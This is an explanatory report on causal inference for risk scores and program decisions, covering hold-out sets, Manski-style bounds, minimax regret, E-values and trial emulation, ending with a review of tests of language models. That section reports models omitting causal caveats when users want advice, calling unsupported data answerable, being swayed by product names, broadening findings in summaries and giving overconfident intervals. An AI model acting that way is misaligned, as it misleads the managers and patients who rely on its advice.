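A hospital can also choose a random hold-out set of patients for whom it calculates no score, so that doctors treat them as they would without one. It then updates its model using only these patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Refitting the score to all patients would make high-risk women look safer than they are, because many of them took aspirin. A hold-out set avoids this problem because the score doesn't affect who in it takes aspirin.

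Patients who had a score but no treatment can't serve as a substitute, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

The hold-out set also shows whether using the score changes outcomes, because it allows a comparison between patients with and without scores. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo's framework lacks such a comparison, since it compares models only with one another and not with using no model. The Colorado child protection trial made this comparison by hiding scores from workers for randomly chosen households, and SCREEN made one for sepsis alerts.

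How many patients to hold out is a trade-off. With too few, the updated score is inaccurate for everyone. With too many, a lot of people go without it. If N is the total number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average harm to a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average harm with a score fitted to n patients, total harm is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Suppose there are 10,000 patients, k₁ is 1, and k₂(n) is 0.5 + 50/n. Holding out 100 patients gives a total of 10,000, the same as having no score. Holding out 1,000 lowers the total to 5,950, the minimum, and holding out 5,000 raises it to 7,550. A real hospital would have to estimate k₁ and k₂, and k₂ is hard to estimate because it depends on how much harm a score fitted to less data would do.

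Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare how the harm from imperfect scores grows with the population size, N, under hold-out sets and other strategies. If the true risks keep changing and a more accurate score always helps more, the harm with hold-out sets can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), provided that larger populations also get more frequent updates. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the harm. If the hospital never updates the score, or refits it to patients whose doctors used it, the harm grows at least in proportion to the population.

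A hold-out set has two weaknesses. First, doctors may learn what raises the score and apply that knowledge to patients whose scores are withheld. A hospital can reduce this problem by withholding scores from whole clinics instead of individual patients. Second, the hold-out set removes the influence of the score but not of ordinary care. Pneumonia patients with asthma would still get prompt treatment, so asthma would still look protective.

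### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a trained model. Before deploying a model, an organization assigns each person a yes or no prediction by coin toss and records their outcomes. If outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have caused the difference. Comparing people by a real model's predictions wouldn't show this, because a good model gives different predictions to people who were already likely to have different outcomes.

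They also estimate how many people the test needs. If a and b are the rates of the outcome in the two groups, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% takes about 175 people per group. For a difference between 30% and 31%, it takes about 16,300. Even these figures are too low for a reliable test, because at that size the expected result only just reaches significance, and the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Roughly doubling the numbers would raise the chance of detection to 80%.

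Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from an online clothing store that had placed recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (P = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (P = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. This example tests the statistics more than whether forecasts influence people, because a position on a web page isn't a forecast.

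The test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If a warning helps half of the people who receive it and harms the other half equally, the groups being compared will have the same average outcome. Finding no difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that predictions are harmless, though finding one is evidence that they affect outcomes.

### The ethics of withholding

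Randomly telling doctors that a patient will die, to see whether more such patients die, would be indefensible. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that the test may be unethical in some settings, and suggest that deploying a model there may be wrong unless another method can detect its influence. Withholding a score is much milder, because doctors receive no false information and patients can still get any treatment.

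Withholding scores from some patients still raises an ethical problem. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that an ordinary trial is justified partly by doubt about whether the treatment works. A hospital that keeps updating a score presumably believes it helps, so the hospital is knowingly giving some patients less help in order to protect future ones. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model fitted to them could be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding scores from whole clinics would treat neighbors alike, but care would then be unequal between places.

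Refusing to withhold scores can also harm patients, because the hospital must then either keep an aging model or update it on data that the model has distorted. The choice is hardest where scores matter most, because a missing score and an inaccurate one are both dangerous there.

SPARRA predicts which people in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors can look up the scores. Chislett and colleagues think withholding the scores could be acceptable, since any harm would probably be small and slow to appear, and the score is only one of many things a doctor considers. They reject withholding alerts from Epic's sepsis model, because sepsis can kill quickly and patients may be too ill to consent.

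Their objection holds only if the alerts help. Before doctors had begun to act, Epic's original model ranked patients no better than chance, so patients without its alerts may have lost very little. By withholding a different sepsis alert from randomly chosen wards, SCREEN showed that the alert reduced deaths. Chislett and colleagues accept that there can be doubt about whether alerts help when a hospital first deploys a model. That is the best time to withhold scores at random. Once a trial has shown that an alert saves lives, withholding it just to keep the model up to date is much harder to justify.

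## How an adviser can state uncertainty about effects

Hospitals often have to decide whether to adopt a program before anyone has run a trial of it, so a person or an AI system advising them has only past records to go on. Suppose one hospital's records show that 400 of 1,000 patients enrolled in a follow-up program after going home. Of those who enrolled, 30% were back in hospital within a month, compared with 20% of the 600 who didn't. A neighboring hospital with similar patients wants to know whether to offer the program. The difference of 10 percentage points doesn't show what effect the program had.

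### Three kinds of uncertainty

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is sampling error, which arises because the records cover a limited number of people. A 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 4.5 to 15.5 points. With 100,000 patients and the same percentages, it would run from 9.4 to 10.6.

The second kind is unmeasured confounding. Staff may have enrolled sicker patients, just as the nurses in the home-visit example mostly visited frail people. In that case, more records of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The interval covers only statistical imprecision. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates this imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets.

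The third kind is doubt about which causal model holds, and it can remain even when analysts have measured every variable they want. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) illustrates this with four artificial data sets, each containing an exposure X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. The causal relationships among the variables differ across the data sets, but in all four, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X, and X and Z have a correlation of 0.7.

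| How Z arises | Estimate without adjusting for Z | Estimate after adjusting for Z | True total effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z causes X and Y (a confounder) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| X and Y both cause Z (a collider) | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| X causes Z, which causes Y (a mediator) | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| One hidden factor causes X and Z, another causes Y and Z | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Adjusting for Z is right only in the top row, and neither summary statistics nor graphs of the data show which row applies. But analysts who adjust only for a value of Z measured before the exposure get the right answer in every row except the last, and that case is probably rare in practice.

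Analysts also make many smaller choices whose effects a confidence interval does not include. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 164 finance teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. The spread of the teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Gao and Xiao gave a similar task to 150 AI agents, which also disagreed. On one question, about trading volume, the choice between counting shares and counting dollars explained 95% of the variation. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. Agreement among several AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

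*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving AI agents different personas was enough to make them reach different, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. It proposes reporting an "m-value", the probability that a plausible way of analyzing the data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. An adviser could give this figure alongside a confidence interval.

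### What the records show without assumptions

Manski's approach begins with what nobody observed. The records don't show how the 600 unenrolled patients would have done in the program, or how the 400 enrolled patients would have done without it. Each of those unknown rates could be anything from 0% to 100%. If everyone enrolled, the share returning to hospital would therefore be between

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 0% = 12% and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 100% = 72%.

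If no one enrolled, it would be between

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0% = 12% and 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 100% = 52%.

The effect of enrolling everyone instead of no one is the difference between these two rates. It lies between 12 − 52 = −40 points and 72 − 12 = +60 points.

Without any data, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100, so using the records halves the range. But for a choice between two options with a yes-or-no outcome, a range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so it can never show whether a program helps or harms. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious method for surveys in 1954 but later judged its results too wide to be useful.

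The same method can be even less informative when applied to opinion polls. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) applies it to a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

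### Assumptions that narrow the range

To narrow the range, an adviser has to assume something about the outcomes nobody saw. Let g be the number of points by which enrolled patients would return to hospital more often than the others if both groups had the same care. If g is the same with and without the program, the return rate would be 30 − 0.6g if everyone enrolled and 20 + 0.4g if no one did. The effect is then

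(30 − 0.6g) − (20 + 0.4g) = 10 − g.

If the enrolled patients' risk of returning was already 10 percentage points higher, the program had no effect on returns, and if it was 15 points higher, the program prevented five returns per 100 patients. The table shows the ranges under different assumptions, including cases where g differs with and without the program.

| Assumption about enrolled patients' underlying risk | Effect on returns to hospital, in points |
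|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| At least as high as other patients' | −40 to +10 |
| Between 0 and 20 points higher | −10 to +10 |
| Within 10 points of other patients' in either direction | 0 to +20 |
| The same as other patients' | +10 |

Dominitz and Manski call limits like the one in the fourth row bounded-variation assumptions. This one looks moderate and rules out any benefit from the program, but it would be wrong if staff had enrolled patients who were 15 points riskier. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

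An adviser should therefore say where a limit comes from. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who did not respond and comparing polls with election results. For the follow-up program, the hospital could look at how often similar patients returned before the program existed. Dominitz and Manski report that machine-learning research usually assumes that missing data resemble the observed data, as in the bottom row, and they found no such research that made weaker assumptions and reported a range.

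Comparing several groups can also narrow a range. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records give ranges of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100% for the chance that patients survive with a certain treatment. If the three doctors' patients would respond equally well to the treatment, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The lower limit comes from the widest range, so even an imprecise study can be useful. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption that the patients would respond equally well would be false.

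### Choosing by minimax regret

A hospital can use the minimax-regret rule to make a reasoned choice even when the range is −40 to +60. The rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one available. If the neighboring hospital enrolls no one and the program would have cut returns by 40 points, the hospital's regret is 40 points. If it enrolls everyone and the program raises them by 60 points, its regret is 60.

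If the hospital must treat everyone alike, the rule favors enrolling no one. But it could also enroll a share of patients, z, by lottery. Its regret is then at most 40(1 − z) if the program helps and 60z if it harms. These are equal when

40(1 − z) = 60z, so z = 0.4,

and the worst regret falls to 24 points. A general formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same answer: 40 × 60 / (40 + 60) = 24. That the first hospital also enrolled 40% is a coincidence.

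If the lottery covers 1,000 patients, the hospital will also learn the program's effect to within about 5.5 points in either direction. It can then enroll everyone or no one, with much less to lose if that choice is wrong.

The best share of patients to enroll depends on the assumptions. If the effect could range from −10 to +10 points, the rule would enroll half of the patients, with a worst regret of 5 points. If it could range from −40 to +10, the rule would enroll 80%, with a worst regret of 8.

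Manski argues that regret is a better basis for such choices than a significance test, because it accounts for how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. But minimax regret gives full weight to the extremes of the range, however unlikely they are. Someone with good reason to think large harm is unlikely could assign probabilities to the possible effects and choose the option with the best average result. The calculation above leaves out the program's cost. If running the program is as bad as five extra returns per 100 patients, the range becomes −35 to +65, and the share to enroll falls to 35%.

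The 24 points also depend on comparing the lottery only with enrolling everyone or no one. If the neighboring hospital could copy how the first hospital's staff chose patients, about 24% of its patients would return, as at the first hospital. The rate can't fall below 12% if everyone or no one enrolls, so the worst regret relative to those policies would be only 12 points. Copying the selection may be the better choice if the staff can explain how they select people, but the hospital wouldn't learn whether the program works.

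*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms requiring "equal treatment of equals" may rule out treating similar people differently. But a lottery gives everyone the same chance, and this objection to it is weakest when nobody knows which option is better.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from an estimate and asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. One common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2016. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, it depends only on the risk ratio, RR:

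E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Enrolled patients returned to hospital 1.5 times as often as the others, so the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.37. A hidden factor could explain away the whole association if it had a risk ratio of at least 2.37 with both enrollment and returning to hospital. A factor with a weaker link to one would need a stronger link to the other.

In the home-visit example, frailty was four times as common among visited people as among the others, and it raised the risk of admission at least fivefold. Both figures are well above 2.37, so a confounder that strong could easily explain a risk ratio of 1.5, and could even hide a benefit.

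*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends this kind of comparison with known risk factors. It also recommends naming the suspected confounders and reporting the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate. Here the interval's lower limit is a risk ratio of about 1.2, which has an E-value of 1.7, so an even weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

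*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that an E-value doesn't correct an estimate. It also doesn't show whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the estimated effect exists, and a large E-value doesn't rule out other mistakes, such as adjusting for a collider.

### Drawing the rival explanations

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. An adviser can draw one for each plausible explanation of a pattern and look for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. For the follow-up program, there are at least three plausible explanations.

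| Explanation | Arrows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff enrolled sicker patients | Illness → enrollment; illness → return | Whether enrolled patients had more hospital stays before the program |
| Program nurses notice problems and send patients back | Enrollment → closer observation → return | Who arranged each return, and how ill the patient was |
| The program records returns that other records miss | Enrollment → recording of returns | Records from every hospital in the area |

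The program would deserve a different response in each case. If nurses send patients back early, for example, more returns could mean better care.

A model that ignores how its variables affect each other can mislead policymakers. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of more than 17 million British adults in which smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of Covid-19. The model also included lung disease, which smoking can cause, so it may have hidden some of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result as causal, but France almost left smokers out of its policies to protect vulnerable people.

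### Imitating a trial with existing records

Analysts can avoid some mistakes by describing the randomized trial they would ideally run and imitating it with existing data, a method called target trial emulation. As *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* explains, analysts specify who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how to assign people, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcome to count, which effect to estimate and how to analyze the data. They also report how closely the data let them match each part. A 21-item checklist published in 2025 sets out what to report.

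This helps, for example, in deciding when follow-up should start. Suppose 1,000 patients sign up for a useless program and 1,000 similar patients do not, and 25% of each group return to hospital. The first nurse visit is ten days after discharge, and 100 of those who signed up return before then. An analyst who counts people as enrolled only after a visit will move those 100 into the other group. The return rate is then 150 of 900, or 17%, among the "enrolled" and 350 of 1,100, or 32%, among the rest, so the program seems to have almost halved the risk. In a real trial, researchers would follow everyone from the day of assignment.

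Such mistakes are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias caused by their design.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between the emulation and trial results was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.69) overall and 0.83 among the 62 emulations that matched the trial's design more closely. In 79% of all pairs, chance could explain the difference between the two results, though this can be true of imprecise studies even when their results differ widely.

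These figures may overstate how well the method works. Researchers had publicly registered plans for only 17 of the 49 studies behind the comparisons, and many analysts could have known the trial's result before they finished. Almost all of the pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded behavioral and policy interventions, so it provides little evidence about how well an emulation would work for a follow-up program, a police patrol or a welfare check. Even a perfectly designed emulation depends on measuring the confounders.

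### Predicting risk under a stated treatment policy

A risk score can be unclear about what treatment it assumes. Van Geloven and colleagues identify "causal blind spots" in three common ways of building medical risk models.

Some models include treatment as an input. PREDICT, developed with the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, it gives a risk of 11%. Changing only the drug entry, to say she doesn't take them, lowers the figure to 8%. This doesn't mean she should stop taking the drugs, because people on them had probably had high blood pressure in the past, which raised their risk and was the reason for the prescription.

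Other developers use only patients who had the treatment, or only those who didn't. This has the same problem, because treated patients differ from untreated ones. In a review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, all 58 studies included only people who had received it. Yet the stated main aim of 11 studies was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

A third approach is to ignore treatment. QRISK3 estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk, and British family doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins. The estimate does not account for statins that patients began taking during those ten years. A patient's score may therefore be low partly because similar patients later took the drugs. The same approach produced the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

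van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which decision a model should support and to predict the risk under each option. For statins, a model could estimate

P(Y | X, do(start now)) and P(Y | X, do(never start)),

where Y is a heart attack or stroke within ten years and X is what the doctor knows about the patient. "Start later if a doctor recommends it" is a different policy and needs its own prediction. These are conditional forecasts for individual patients. Randomized trials can supply them directly, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. With ordinary records, developers also need data on confounders and on when people started and stopped treatment.

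### The same advice in two versions

An adviser who relies only on a risk score might tell the neighboring hospital's doctors:

> This patient has a 30% risk of returning to hospital within a month, which is high. Enroll the patient in the follow-up program.

If the 30% comes from past enrollees, it is the risk with the program, and the doctor learns nothing about the risk without it. The advice also assumes that the patients at highest risk gain the most, which is risk targeting rather than benefit targeting. A more useful version would address the hospital's managers:

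> We recommend enrolling half of the next 1,000 eligible patients by lottery and giving the others usual care. Compared with usual care for everyone, enrolling everyone would change returns to hospital by between 10 fewer and 10 more per 100 patients. Sampling error widens this range by about 5 at each end. The range assumes that, with the same care, past enrollees were between 0 and 20 percentage points more likely to return than other patients. The 20-point limit matters most, because without it the program might prevent as many as 40 returns per 100 patients. If the return rates of the two lottery groups differ by more than about 18 points, the assumption is wrong.

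This version gives the action, the comparison, the range of effects, the most important assumption and a result that would refute it. The 18 points allow for sampling error in both the old records and the lottery. The risk score alone would give managers nothing specific to dispute. With this version, managers who think staff selected much sicker patients can reject the 20-point limit and see how the answer changes.

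### Whether people can use a range

Managers cannot tell from a range of 10 fewer returns to 10 more whether the program works, but such a wide range is a reason to choose something the hospital can reverse and learn from. One objection is that such advice will paralyze decision-makers, but if the neighboring hospital puts off the decision, it is in effect enrolling no one. Under the same assumption, enrolling no one has a worst regret of 10 points, twice that of the lottery.

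Advisers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the study, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty and 4.31 when it gave a range, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 when the text said only that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

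In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A vague caveat could lower trust in both. Individual reactions vary more than these averages suggest. In studies reviewed by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

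The evidence better supports the objection that people ignore how wide a range is. In a second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers might therefore react to a range of −10 to +10 much as they would to one of −40 to +60. An adviser can reduce this problem by saying what the hospital should do at each end of the range.

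People seem to make better use of information about uncertainty when they have a decision to make. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) asked participants to use temperature forecasts to decide whether to send aid to alpaca farmers in Peru. Participants chose more cautiously when the forecast covered a wider range of temperatures or when the forecaster expressed less confidence in it. This suggests that an adviser can usefully give both a range and a judgment of how reliable the underlying model is. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw a single temperature.

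But participants in these experiments had to choose, while real managers can delay or set the advice aside. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* warns that some decision-makers may disregard information with explicit uncertainty, although the small group of forecast users it surveyed reported a fairly high tolerance for it. None of the experiments tested ranges that depend on an assumption about confounding, which are harder to understand than a range of temperatures. A health service could test such ranges by randomly assigning hospitals to receive different versions of the recommendation, then comparing managers' decisions and patients' outcomes.

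## What tests of language models show about causal advice

Managers and officials can now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, whether to start a program or how to choose people for it. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models can usually explain why a correlation might not mean that one thing causes the other, but often leave this out when someone asks them what to do.

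### The same data, with and without a request for advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six short descriptions of correlations. In one, firms using AI had cut their labor costs by 15% on average, which might only reflect the size and industry of the firms that adopt AI. Half of the prompts were requests to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other half were requests for management advice. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder.

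Okumura tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Their answers were cautious 235 times out of 240 for the first kind of prompt and 35 times out of 240 for the second. 34 of those 35 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or a plan, and only one answer in 200 was cautious. In a second experiment, Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, and the share of cautious answers rose from 14% to 91%.

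So the models could usually identify the problem. The experiment exaggerates the difference between the study prompts and the advice prompts, though, because only the study prompts mentioned causes. The evidence was also too weak for a causal claim in all six scenarios, so a model that rejected every comparison would have got a perfect score, while a manager needs one that rejects only the bad ones. The follow-up request is easy to make, but a manager who knows to make it probably already suspects the problem.

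### Reasoning from a stated causal diagram

The first tests gave models all the information they needed. Jin and colleagues published CLadder in 2023, with about 10,000 questions that each included a causal diagram and the relevant probabilities. Even the best models of the time made systematic errors on its questions about interventions, according to Okumura. In Corr2Cause, models had to identify which causal claims follow from a list of correlations.

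In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested 12 language models on artificial data sets, each with a story describing what causes what. Every model recovered the causal diagrams from the stories almost perfectly. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, which increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it.

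The models differed far more in judging whether the data could answer a question. The subsidy in the farming story is an instrument, something that changes who gets a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Under certain assumptions, researchers can use it to estimate the treatment's effect on the farmers whose decision it changed, but generally not the average effect on all farmers. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could answer a question when they couldn't, usually on the grounds that the story contained an instrument.

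The table shows how often six of the models passed the tasks that could be marked right or wrong, including tasks where the right answer was to decline. One exam imitated the mix of problems in real data sets, and a harder one focused on effects and noisy measurements.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
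| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 lost some points on the realistic exam because its provider's safety filter blocked answers. GPT-6 Astra did very well on both. But Leban and colleagues report that models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. This is the more worrying failure for someone choosing a program, because the model gives a number that the records can't support.

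### Finding a confounder or a bad proxy without help

Real data sets don't come with an explanation of their causes. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions written in five versions each. In the easiest version, they named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it. In the hardest, they asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. The best model, o4-mini, scored 61% on the easiest version and 18% on the hardest. When it could write and run code, it scored 57% on the easiest and 33% on the hardest.

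The team also invented data on a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink healthy when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it healthy every time. Newer models may well do better on the same questions.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. It simulated systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards, whose output had dropped. Each model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls and then had to recommend a fix. A simulator scored the fix on the system's true goal, which the model never saw. The controls' causal roles were assigned at random, so the models could not rely on textbook knowledge.

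GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of cases. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested the top ones, found one in 51%. Correlations were evidently a good source of ideas, as long as an experiment followed. The table shows the share of systems each model fixed for five of the nine kinds of trap.

| Why the obvious fix fails | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
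|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes something harmless look like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| A confounder reverses the apparent direction of an effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true goal | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems per row, each run three times. The third row most closely resembles a bad proxy, and the models did fairly well there. The prompt described how the researchers would grade the answers, which may have warned the models not to trust the reported outcome. The last row is relevant to benefit targeting, but its systems also had a second cause to fix, so the low scores don't show that the models always missed the subgroup. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote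 the correct policy for each subgroup but left the other cause unfixed.

Chen and colleagues also gave models questions that named the effect to measure. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the simplest ones correctly in at least one setup. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired almost none of the failing systems, which suggests that a model can know how to measure an effect without being able to work out which effect to measure.

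Language models are good at finding faults when asked to look. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight prediction models on records from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies treated a known danger as protective, much like the asthma rule for pneumonia. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions from the copies, and Liu and Yang asked it to list problems without telling it that flaws had been planted. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, while a script written for the purpose found all 24.

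It also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities. Liu and Yang then took 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had read out of the unaltered models and tested them on later patients. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A hospital could use such an audit to decide what to investigate, but acting directly on the findings would be unwise. The reversed risk factors were also easy to detect because they contradicted medical knowledge. A model that merely understated a danger, because doctors had treated it well, would be harder to catch.

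Language models can estimate causal effects much better when they follow a fixed procedure. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten artificial data sets when it had tools for causal analysis, and did far worse with a prompt alone. But the researchers had fixed the analysis plan in advance, and a confounder is easiest to miss when choosing the plan.

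### Predicting what a policy will do

An adviser often has to judge whether a result from one place will hold in another. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers and asked 19 models to predict whether each effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent. The best models were right about 84% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from memorization, since the papers are public.

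In another task, models saw a finding from one study and had to predict the result of a similar study elsewhere. One pair of studies measured how subsidies affected insurance take-up, one in rural China and the other on a US insurance exchange. Models averaged 75%, while copying the first study's answer would have scored 70%. When the two studies disagreed, the average fell to 44%, about 12 points lower than when the models saw no example. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than the rest, at 81%.

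The models did worst on policies that had no significant effect, getting only 19% of those cases right. A health service considering a program like Camden's has reason to be wary of this weakness. Plausible programs often don't work, and a model that predicts an effect from nearly everything will miss most of the ones that fail.

A language model that predicts people's behavior well may still misjudge what would change it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Language models that predicted people's answers about equally well differed in how accurately they estimated the messages' effects. Choosing the prompt that best predicted the answers of people who had seen no message made the estimates of those effects less accurate.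 An agency that tuned a model on records from before a new program began could likewise make its estimates of the program's effects less accurate.

### Overstated summaries

Many people will learn about research findings through a language model's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened findings by dropping a limit on whom a finding covered, changing a past result into the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one trial, for example, two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

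ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For Claude models the figure was never above 20%. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

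These faults concern how broadly a claim applies, and most have little to do with mistaking an association for an effect. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked four older models to summarize the 200 abstracts, the models added a recommendation in 1.5% to 3% of cases and removed one in 2% to 5%. They didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, and a large trial may justify stating a finding in the present tense.

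All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, but newer models may have the same tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping statements for reporting science, while people disliked them. Language models also rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did.

### Confidence in causal claims

Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. Leban and colleagues asked models for 95% intervals around estimated effects, and the intervals missed the true effect more than 5% of the time on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow, so a manager relying on it would underestimate the uncertainty.

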